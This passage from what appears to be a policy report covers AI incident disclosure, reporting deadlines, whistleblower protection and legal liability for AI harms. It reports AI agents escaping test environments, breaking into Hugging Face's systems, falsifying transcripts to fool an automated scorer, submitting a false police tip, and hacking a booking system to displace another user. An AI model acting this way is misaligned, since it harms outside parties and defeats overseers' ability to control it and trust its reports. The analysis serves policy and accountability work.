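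Anthropic and the outside firm that built the tests had misunderstood each other about whether the test machines were connected to the internet. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access. Anthropic therefore attributed the incidents mainly to faulty operations, and thought the models had reasonably believed that real systems were part of a simulation.

Anthropic changed its view in September, when closer analysis showed that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that their targets were real and had been willing to risk harm to complete the task. It admitted that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed, partly because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. Its first search had also missed the January incident. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

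The Anthropic case is a good argument for disclosing incidents in stages. If Anthropic had waited until it understood the models' behaviour, the affected organisations would have had over a month less to repair their systems. The drawback is that many people will remember the first, milder explanation. A company should therefore label an early account of the causes as provisional and publish any correction as prominently as the original.

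METR's terms for investigating the four incidents are much broader than those at OpenAI. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks, and both sides can extend it. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it.

In August, Anthropic described new safeguards in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. When a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, software now blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The problems Anthropic disclosed in October had a different source, because in some of them the model had a legitimate reason to be on a real website.

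On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it submitted a form suggesting that it might have information about a case. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. The site had marked it as spam and never forwarded it to detectives.

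The tip did little damage, but a more convincing one could have sent detectives after an innocent person, and nobody would have given a warning for almost three months. Better monitoring shortens the time a company takes to notice an incident, and a legal deadline shortens the time it then takes to tell anyone. A company should publish the dates on which it noticed and first disclosed an incident, so that outsiders can tell which step was slow.

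Anthropic said it had notified every government agency involved and briefed the White House. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reported that the company had also cut live web access for its internal evaluations. This was a sensible stopgap, but Anthropic will eventually have to test how its models behave on real websites, since customers use them there. It could begin with sites whose owners have agreed to take part.

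### Reporting deadlines

Most of these disclosures were at least arguably voluntary. California, New York and the EU have adopted rules requiring developers to report some incidents.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of the most capable models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
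| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of such models, to the state | A similar list of incidents | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, rules for models | Developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, to the AI Office | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay"; the code of practice sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | Providers, to national authorities | Serious incidents | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for widespread harm or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |

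SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and, as later amended, it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's duty for general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce it since August 2026. The EU's duty for high-risk systems will begin when the postponed rules for those systems take effect.

The definition of a reportable incident matters more than the reporting deadline. Under SB 53, a critical safety incident usually involves death, injury or a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The break-in at Hugging Face caused none of these harms, but one other part of the definition might cover it. A developer must also report a model that deceives the developer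 to evade its controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

OpenAI's agents falsified records of their own actions, and ExploitGym was designed to test hacking, not deception. But Wijk and colleagues found that the agents' stated reason for tampering with transcripts was always to trick the automated scorer, not people. A company could argue that the agents never set out to deceive the developer. A law meant to give the state early warning should not depend on whom the agents meant to deceive. California could instead require a report whenever a model escapes its test environment or enters someone else's systems without permission.

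The EU's code of practice has a more suitable category, serious cybersecurity breaches involving a developer's model, which the developer has five days to report. But the research model behind most of the attack was never on the market, so Europe's rules may not cover it, as The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out. Sol, which accounted for about 5% of the agents involved, was publicly available, so the duty to report might depend on its involvement alone.

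If the reporting period starts when a company discovers an incident, a company that investigates slowly gets more time to report. OpenAI's responders saw part of the problem on 27 June but did not connect it to Hugging Face until 20 July. Regulators could instead start the period when a company first has reasonable grounds to suspect an incident, and accept that some reports will be false alarms.

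A deployer such as the bank gets most of its reporting deadlines from older rules on data protection and finance, which are often stricter than these laws. An EU bank, for example, generally has to send its supervisor an initial report on a major technology failure within 24 hours of becoming aware of it, whether or not an LLM was involved.

### Employees who report problems

Employees often know about an incident before anyone outside the company. Blumenthal's letter quotes an OpenAI staff member who told *Time* that inside the company "related incidents have been happening for a while". Employees who report such incidents may lose their job, visa or valuable shares. In 2024, after Vox reported that former OpenAI staff could lose shares for criticising the company, OpenAI released them from the agreements that allowed this.

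SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against certain employees who report concerns to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or someone inside the company with power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law, or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and inform officers and directors every quarter. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

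This protection has two large gaps. It covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer on another team who comes across evidence may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. It also applies only if the danger is catastrophic. Someone who noticed agents exchanging messages in May might have found it odd, but would have had no good way of knowing where it would lead. Early warnings are usually this unclear, and employees should be protected from dismissal for reporting them without having to predict a disaster.

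New York's general labour law covers more people, including former employees and individual contractors, and protects reports of any violation of law or substantial danger to public health or safety. In the EU, the AI Office opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025, and people who report breaches of the AI Act have had protection against retaliation since August 2026. A US federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025 would protect people who report AI security weaknesses, and would stop companies from using contracts to remove that protection.

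The law can compensate employees who are fired for raising concerns, but a company that wants early warnings has to make reporting routine. The bank could let any employee open an incident report, require an answer within a day, and send a sample of closed reports to internal audit. An auditor who finds that the same team keeps dismissing worrying reports can then raise the pattern with the board without any employee having to become a whistleblower.

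### Candour and liability

A thorough investigation produces evidence that regulators and injured people can use in court. American companies often hire investigators through their lawyers, which may let them keep the findings confidential. The security firm CrowdStrike was one of the experts assisting OpenAI's outside lawyers. In November, California sued OpenAI over the attack, so companies have good reason to consider lawsuits when they decide how much to publish.

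Suppose a bank discovers an incident that no outsider has noticed. Reporting it would cost R in fines, claims and lost business. Hiding it would cost C if it later came out, which would happen with probability q. A bank that cared only about money would report if R was less than q × C. If C is £50 million and q is 20%, it would report only if doing so cost less than £10 million. Governments can encourage reporting by making it cheaper, punishing concealment more heavily, or making discovery more likely through inspections and whistleblower protection.

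By 20 July, OpenAI had little to gain from silence because Hugging Face had already found one of OpenAI's internal network names in its own evidence. Anthropic's July disclosure is a better sign of candour. The affected organisations had not detected the break-ins, so Anthropic could probably have kept quiet for longer, although OpenAI's announcement had made people more likely to ask.

The US government has tried both threats and rewards. When the White House announced an executive order and an accord with the industry in September 2026, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). The tone changed after Anthropic's October disclosure. The White House's new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to report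 incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). AiSeek's *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026), a summary of press coverage, describes the demand as binding on all AI companies but adds that the administration had not specified any penalties.

By mid-November the task force had advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for at least 12 months for companies that voluntarily disclose critical incidents, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news article by the software company Emergent. Officials thought that existing enforcement standards could discourage companies from sharing information. The account comes from an unnamed official describing a closed meeting, so the exact terms are uncertain, including whether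 reckless companies would lose the protection.

Some relief from penalties is reasonable, because the government needs information about incidents it would never find by itself. But broad protection for anyone who reports would also cover a company that had ignored warnings for months and came forward just before a newspaper exposed it. Nor would it shield companies from state lawsuits such as California's or from victims' claims, which may worry them more than federal fines.

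AI regulators could copy a reporting system used in American aviation. Since the 1970s, pilots and others have been able to report safety problems confidentially to NASA, which does not regulate them. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents.

A similar rule for AI companies could reduce fines when a company reports an incident promptly and completely, but not when it concealed the incident or had failed to repair a fault it knew about. Victims would keep their right to compensation. SB 53 already exempts incident reports from California's public records law, and from 2027 the state must publish an anonymised annual summary. This protects sensitive details, but other developers may need to hear about a new kind of failure before the next summary is published.

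### A federal investigator

Even a broad reporting rule lets the company decide what its report contains. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, propose a federal body to investigate serious AI incidents. They point out that, as far as they know, everyone who examined the Hugging Face attack from OpenAI's side did so with OpenAI's consent. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* summarises their article for *The Guardian*.

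One proposal for a US body to investigate AI incidents takes as its model the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air crashes and other transport accidents in the United States. The new body could compel companies to hand over documents and testify, and could bring in outside experts such as METR. To protect developers, it would open an investigation only after a clearly defined trigger, limit its inquiry to that incident, and keep certain information confidential. Congress could also give it priority over other agencies, so that a company did not face several investigations of the same facts.

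Other features of the NTSB would help with the conflict between candour and liability. It is separate from the aviation regulator, so it can criticise the regulator's mistakes. It recommends changes but cannot impose fines. US law keeps its accident reports out of lawsuits for damages, though injured people can still sue using other evidence. Manufacturers and airlines supply technical staff to its investigations but may not send lawyers.

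The comparison with aviation has limits. The NTSB investigates accidents involving machines that engineers understand well, whereas a developer may be unable to explain its own model's behaviour. A government body would also struggle to hire people with the right skills, since the companies it investigated would pay them much more. Plane crashes are obvious, but an AI incident may go unnoticed in a log for months, so an investigator would depend on reporting rules and whistleblowers to learn of incidents.

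Even so, an investigator with legal powers could have asked the questions that OpenAI excluded, such as who decided to continue on 27 June and what they knew. As a smaller first step, Congress could require developers to preserve the models, logs and training records involved in a serious incident. Airlines already have to preserve wreckage and flight recorders after a crash. Without a similar duty, a developer could delete the model before an investigator could test it.

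## Legal duties and liability today

People seeking compensation for a loss need a legal ground for a claim and a person or company to bring it against. They cannot sue the LLM system, because it has no *legal personality*, the status that lets people and companies own property, make contracts and owe damages. According to Solicitors Journal, no court seems to have decided a case directly about harm from an autonomous AI agent, but in disputes over older software judges have looked for the people and companies behind it.

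### Routes to compensation

Someone who has a contract with the bank can usually start with the contract. Anyone else needs one of the routes below, and a customer may need them too.

| Route | What the claimant must prove | Whom they usually sue |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The defendant owed them a duty of care, was careless and foreseeably caused their loss | Any firm or person whose carelessness contributed |
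| Product liability | The product had a defect, and the defect caused the harm | The manufacturer, and sometimes the importer or seller |
| A principal's liability for its agent | Someone did wrong while acting for the defendant | The employer, or the firm that gave the authority to act |
| Consumer law | A business misled consumers or treated them unfairly | The firm that dealt with the consumer; a public authority often brings the case |
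| Discrimination law | A decision or practice put people at a disadvantage because of race, sex, age, disability or a similar characteristic | The employer, lender or landlord, and sometimes its supplier |

Negligence is the most general basis for a claim. Suppose the bank's assistant wrongly tells a customer that closing a savings account carries no penalty, and the customer loses £400. To win, the customer would have to show that the bank was careless, for example by never testing the assistant on questions about penalties. If the bank had tested it thoroughly and the error was rare, the claim might fail.

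Courts judge carelessness partly by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. Under the formula Judge Learned Hand set out in a 1947 American case, a defendant is negligent if it omits a precaution whose cost B is less than P × L, where P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss. If a bank skipped a £20,000 test that would have cut the chance of a £500,000 loss from 10% to 2%, it looks careless, because the test would have saved £40,000 on average. English courts weigh similar factors without the formula.

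The customer will rarely know these numbers, because the test results and logs are in the bank's files. It may also be impossible to trace why the model gave a particular answer. Anat Lior, a law professor quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, thinks courts can often establish fault without knowing why. If a driverless car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from the event itself. This inference works for obvious errors but less well for a refused loan, since a careful human might have refused it too.

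Another law professor, Ryan Calo, told Axios that if American courts regard AI as socially useful, they are unlikely under current law to impose *strict liability* (liability without proof of carelessness) on AI makers. Claimants would then have to show negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, and the industry is still working out what good practice is. A developer's published safety framework could become useful evidence, because it shows which precautions the developer thought necessary.

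Under *vicarious liability*, employers generally have to pay for harm that employees negligently cause in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of senior lawyers and academics, published a non-binding statement on AI harms under the law of England and Wales. According to Solicitors Journal, the taskforce found vicarious liability hard to apply directly to an AI system, because the system is not a legal person who can commit a wrong. If a bank clerk carelessly passes on a chatbot's mistake, the bank may be liable for the clerk's negligence. A bank that replaces the clerk with software could therefore be harder to sue, unless the claimant can show that the bank was careless in deploying the software.

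Courts have also had to decide whose knowledge counts when software makes a contract. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a failure in a trading platform's systems led to trades at about 250 times the market price. A majority of Singapore's highest court looked at what the programmer had known when writing the trading program. This approach makes sense for software that always responds to the same input in the same way, but it is harder to apply to LLMs because nobody writes a rule for each thing they might do.

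Claimants often do not have to prove carelessness under consumer and discrimination law. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that this power and state law on civil wrongs could both apply to AI agents. Individuals cannot sue under the FTC's statute, so they mostly rely on similar state laws.

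American discrimination law covers intentional bias, and much of it also covers *disparate impact*, where a practice that looks neutral disadvantages a protected group. A rejected job applicant has to identify the practice and show its unequal effect. The employer can then defend the practice, typically by showing that it is necessary for the job. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, but individuals can still bring them.

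### Companies and their chatbots' answers

Courts have been least hesitant to impose liability when a company's own chatbot misleads someone. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt used the chatbot on Air Canada's website to plan a trip after a grandmother's death. It told Moffatt that passengers could apply for the airline's bereavement discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. The answer linked to another page of the site that excluded completed travel from the discount, and Air Canada refused to pay.

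Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". In February 2024 the tribunal rejected this and found the airline liable for *negligent misrepresentation*, which means making a false statement, without reasonable care, to someone who reasonably relies on it. Customers had no reason to think that one part of the website was more accurate than another. The tribunal awarded about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

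The decision is final, but it does not bind other courts. The tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the website, so it did not have to decide whether software can be an agent in the legal sense. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* is therefore a good guide to the savings account example, but not to a case in which a fraudster tricks the assistant into making a payment.

A German court reached a similar result on a much larger scale in June 2026, when it held Google liable for the AI summaries in its search results. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, reports that Google could not avoid liability by arguing that users can check the answers themselves or know not to trust AI blindly. The court regarded the summaries as "above all an expression of Google's business activities". Google had both developed and deployed the AI, so the court did not have to divide responsibility between two firms.

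American law might produce a different result. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 generally protects online services from liability for information that someone else provides. An ordinary search result mostly repeats another website's words, whereas an AI summary is new text. That seems a good reason to deny Google the protection, but American courts have not settled the question.

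The security technologist Bruce Schneier, who supports the German ruling, estimates that Google could be producing 16,000 wrong summaries a second, based on five trillion searches a year and a 10% error rate. The true number is probably lower, because his estimate assumes that every search produces a summary. Most errors harm nobody, but a few can be very serious. The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google in Ontario because a summary falsely identified him as a sex offender.

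### Chatbots as products

Product liability developed for goods such as cars and medicines, and American courts have long disagreed about whether it covers software. If a court accepts that a chatbot is a product, the claimant can challenge its design without reconstructing every decision its maker took. But in many American states the claimant must also show that a safer design was feasible, which can require much the same evidence as a negligence claim.

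The best-known test was *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after long conversations, some of them sexual, with a Character.AI chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI and Google in October 2024. Google had made a $2.7 billion licensing deal with Character.AI and rehired its founders. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* describes her argument that the companies should be strictly liable because they had failed to prevent harm from minors' foreseeable use of their products.

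In May 2025 the judge let most of the claims go ahead. The judge accepted that the app could be a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of reliable age checks, rather than the ideas in its conversations. The judge also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment.

eWEEK's *Google and Character.AI Settle Teen Suicide Lawsuits* concludes that the litigation established that chatbot apps can be products. This goes a little too far. A single trial judge made the ruling before hearing any evidence, and other courts can disagree. In January 2026 the companies agreed in principle to settle this and several other families' lawsuits. The filings contained no admission of liability, as Fortune (2026) reported. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or ask to reopen it.

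A settlement can compensate a family years sooner than a trial and appeals would, but it leaves the legal question open in other cases. Axios reports that OpenAI faces about a dozen lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to deaths, mental distress or public danger, so another court may soon have to decide that question.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) explicitly includes software in its definition of a product. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service from 9 December 2026, and member states must put it into national law by then. Older products stay under the 1985 directive. Courts will have to decide when a new version of an old assistant has changed enough to count as a new product.

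If a pharmacy chain's chatbot recommends ten times the safe dose of a medicine and a customer ends up in hospital, several companies may be liable. The customer does not have to prove that anyone was careless.

| Company | When it is liable |
|---|---|
| Integrator that built the chatbot | As the manufacturer, if the chatbot is defective |
| Pharmacy | As a manufacturer too, if it presents the chatbot as its own product |
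| Developer of the underlying model | As the maker of a component, if the model was defective and made the chatbot defective |
| Importer or authorised representative in the EU | If the manufacturer is outside the EU |
| Firm that substantially modifies the chatbot without the manufacturer's consent | As the manufacturer of the modified version |
| Distributor | If no liable company in the EU is identifiable and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of the customer's request |

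A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people can rightly expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including how people would foreseeably use the product and any ability it has to keep learning after release. The release of a better model does not by itself make an older one defective.

The customer still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once the customer presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the customer only has to show that a defect or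 causal link is likely. The company can try to rebut each of these presumptions.

Some other provisions suit LLM systems particularly well. If a defect in the chatbot and an attacker's planted instruction together cause the injury, the attacker's role does not reduce what the company owes the customer. The company also cannot exclude its liability in the terms of use. When several companies are liable for the same damage, each can be required to pay the full amount and can then recover shares from the others. A manufacturer remains liable for defects that arise after release from software updates under its control, or from its failure to supply updates needed for safety.

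A model's developer can defend itself by showing that the defect came from the design of the pharmacy's chatbot, or from instructions that the integrator gave the developer. A company can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless national law removes this defence. This argument would be hard to make about false answers or prompt injection, which researchers have documented for years.

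The directive's main limit is the kind of harm it covers. Individuals can claim compensation for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. The bank customer who lost £400 would have no claim, and neither would an applicant whom a screening tool unfairly rejected. The directive also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. Claimants generally have three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, and their right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product reached the market.

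A second directive, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped some of the people left out. The European Commission proposed it in September 2022 for claims that depend on fault. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Claims for discrimination or purely financial loss therefore depend on other EU laws and on the separate rules of 27 member states.

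### Suing the supplier of a hiring tool

A lawsuit under American discrimination law is more promising for rejected applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software, and got none of them. He sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

Workday argued that it was not the employer, and in July 2024 the judge agreed that it was not an employment agency either, since it did not find candidates for its customers. But the judge accepted that the company, not its software, could be the employers' legal *agent*, because they had plausibly delegated to it the traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates (Akin Gump, *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, 2026). An applicant may therefore be able to sue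 the supplier as well as the employer.

In May 2025 the court gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim. Workday objected that its tools might affect applicants differently at each employer. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) reports that the judge thought Mobley had adequately alleged a common policy of using Workday's recommendation system to score, sort, rank or screen applicants. The group could be very large. AI Law Wiki's *Mobley v Workday Inc* cites 1.1 billion rejections through the platform, though many people must have been rejected more than once.

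News coverage has sometimes overstated later rulings. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, Heather Bussing summed up the effect of the 6 March 2026 order as "not much, carry on". In June the judge dismissed some claims and kept others, according to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* (2026). FMG Law explains that the disability claims can continue on the theory that the software treats employment gaps, which may result from illness, as a reason to reject people.

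In April 2026 the two sides were still exchanging evidence, and no trial date had been reported. No court has found that Workday's tools discriminated against anyone, and Mobley may fail to prove that they did. But suppliers can no longer assume that only their customers could be liable under discrimination law.

### How the EU AI Act divides duties

Unlike these routes, the AI Act mainly imposes duties on companies that apply before anyone is hurt. Public authorities enforce it, and the fines go to public budgets rather than to victims.

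For high-risk systems, the Act places most duties on the provider. Before selling a system, the provider must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, prepare technical documents and show that it meets the legal requirements. A deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign people to oversee the system, keep its logs and make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using such a system at work. If a deployer has reason to think that the system poses a serious risk even when used as instructed, it must stop using it and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities.

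A deployer can become a provider without intending to. *Article 25*, as published by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, lists three ways this can happen.

| What the bank does | Example | Exception or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Puts its own name on a high-risk system | Sells another firm's loan-scoring system under its brand | A contract can allocate the duties differently |
| Substantially modifies a high-risk system | Retrains it to assess a new kind of loan | The system must still be high-risk afterwards |
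| Changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk | Uses a general chatbot to score loan applicants | The chatbot's original provider may owe no help |

The third case matters most for LLM systems because a general-purpose model can do many things. A manager at the bank could change the customer assistant's purpose by adding a few sentences to its system prompt, and the bank would then have all the duties of a provider.

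The original provider would no longer count as the provider of that system, but it would normally have to help the bank. Since amendments in July 2026, this includes supplying adequate technical documents, disclosing known limits and failure modes, and giving targeted access for tests. This duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. One sentence in a developer's terms could therefore leave the bank responsible for a system it cannot properly examine. In that case, it would be sensible for the bank to choose a different supplier before launch, because it will have little leverage afterwards.

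Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model inside it to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. This requirement exempts suppliers of many free open-source tools, but not suppliers of general-purpose models. Under the 2026 amendments, breaches of these duties can also bring a fine. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels research centre CERRE, reported in June that the EU's AI Office was still writing guidelines on these responsibilities and on what counts as a substantial modification.

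These provider and deployer duties, like the logging duties, do not apply yet because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed all of Articles 25 and 26. Other parts of the Act are already in force.

| Rules | Date from which they apply |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses, such as manipulating people in harmful ways; duty to support staff's understanding of AI | 2 February 2025 |
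| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| Duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse images | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk duties for listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
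| High-risk duties for AI in certain regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

Both providers and deployers must support their staff's understanding of AI, but the July amendments weakened this duty from ensuring a sufficient level of knowledge to taking measures to support its development. National authorities gained their powers to enforce the Act on 2 August 2026, although Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) points out that enforcement can start only once each country has set up its authority.

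The new ban on sexual images shows how the Act can divide responsibility when a system has both lawful and unlawful uses. A provider breaks the rule if it intends its system to make such images, or if it lacks reasonable safeguards and people can foreseeably and repeatedly get the system to make them. The provider therefore has to anticipate other people's misuse. A deployer breaks the rule only if it uses a system for the purpose of making such images.

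The postponement may also affect people who sue. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court can presume that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule. Until the high-risk duties apply, a claimant probably cannot point to a breach of them and has to rely on another safety law or one of the directive's other presumptions.

### Blaming the AI

California now bars the kind of argument that Air Canada made. Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

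Under AB 316, defendants can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, that something else caused it, or that another person was partly at fault. If a Californian bank's assistant obeyed a planted instruction, the bank could argue that a fraudster had written the instruction and that the bank had taken reasonable care to guard against such attacks, but not that the assistant had acted alone. The law probably changes few results, since courts were already unsympathetic to the defence it bars, but it saves claimants from arguing the point every time.

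California's own suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face, may show how strong the remaining defences are. *California sues OpenAI, alleging it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (Los Angeles Times, November 2026) reports that the state alleges the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The warning signs that OpenAI's staff saw in May and June help the state's case. OpenAI could reply that its employees did not understand what they were seeing and that no one had dealt with an attack like this before.

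No court has ruled on the suit. To decide it, a court may have to say how much warning makes an agent's behaviour foreseeable, which would matter to every developer. If judges required a warning about the exact attack, a developer could almost always say its agents had surprised it. It seems fairer to ask whether the developer should have expected some kind of escape, because safeguards such as network isolation work against many attacks. More than a dozen state attorneys general have also asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the incident, according to Axios, so other cases may follow.

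### The dispute in Washington

The Trump administration wants to rely mainly on existing law to control AI systems. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks think liability law would be more effective than new rules. Trump has said that the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand. On 29 September 2026, AI executives signed a set of safety commitments at the White House, which Trump called "morally binding".

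Under existing law, judges can apply general principles to a new technology without waiting for Congress, and a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it. However, the legal experts in Eastland's report doubt that current product liability and cybersecurity law is strong enough to hold anyone responsible for what agents do. Few precedents establish how careful a developer must be, or how to divide the cost of harm between the developer and the firm that deployed the agent. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) also finds essential gaps in liability, especially for developers.

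Criminal law fits even less well, because American hacking law generally punishes people who intentionally access a computer without permission. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the break-in at Hugging Face, and software has no intent in the legal sense. Ohm warned senators about this problem and recommended strict liability for developers.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would make developers and operators liable for hacking by AI agents under both civil and criminal law (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, 1 October 2026). When Hawley announced the plan, Roll Call reported that AI firms would be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment.

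Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk, which is harder to prove than negligence. It suits criminal penalties but is a demanding standard for compensation. A developer that never thought to check whether its test machines could reach the internet might be negligent without being reckless. Victims could be worse off if the bill replaced state negligence claims, but the higher standard would do little harm if the bill added to them.

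Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has drafted the CLAIM Act, which focuses on developers. It would clarify their liability when their agents cause harm and make it easier for third parties to sue them (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Third parties most need help because they have no contract with the developer and never chose to use its product. The act was still a draft in October.

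Several older proposals would cover more than hacking. One of them, the AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would create federal product liability claims against developers for defective design, failure to warn, broken promises about the product and unreasonably dangerous defects, according to Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. It would also cover deployers who substantially alter or misuse a system, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*. Under the bill, people could sue after enactment over harm that occurred before it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section* summary. Companies would probably object that this changes the rules after they have acted.

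The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March 2026, would require developers and deployers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). Senate negotiators were working on another draft in September. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that this draft combined a duty of care for AI firms with a federal power to block unsafe models, and would override state AI laws.

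Overriding state law could undermine the administration's preference for lawsuits, because American negligence and product liability law is mostly state law. A bill that removed every state rule affecting AI developers could leave injured people with very little to sue under, while one that removed only AI-specific statutes such as AB 316 would leave ordinary negligence and product liability claims in place. The March draft seems closer to the narrower bill, since it might preserve a good deal of general state law. Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse.

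### Developers, deployers and users

The law is clearest for people who present a model's work as their own. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for submitting court decisions that ChatGPT had invented and then standing by them when challenged. The lawyers were responsible for checking their filings, regardless of how they were drafted.

Liability is much less clear for people who give an agent a lawful task. Axios describes an Australian user who asked an agent to get them into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else from the class. The user apparently did not choose this method. The displaced person is unlikely to sue over a fitness class, but could argue that the user should have supervised the agent, that its deployer should have restricted it, or that its developer should have trained it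 not to break into systems.

| | What courts or regulators can already hold them to | What courts have not settled |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Reasonable care in testing and releasing models; EU duties for general-purpose models; strict liability in the EU for injuries from defective models that reach the market from 9 December 2026 | How far developers answer for agents that other firms deploy; whether American product liability law covers what a chatbot writes; whether Section 230 protects it |
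| Deployer | Reasonable care over what its chatbot tells customers; consumer and discrimination law when software makes or shapes its decisions | How much testing amounts to reasonable care; who pays when an attacker tricks an agent that the deployer had carefully tested and restricted |
| User | The accuracy of work they submit as their own; crimes they deliberately use an agent to commit | Whether they answer for an unlawful method that they neither requested nor expected |

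## Contracts and insurance

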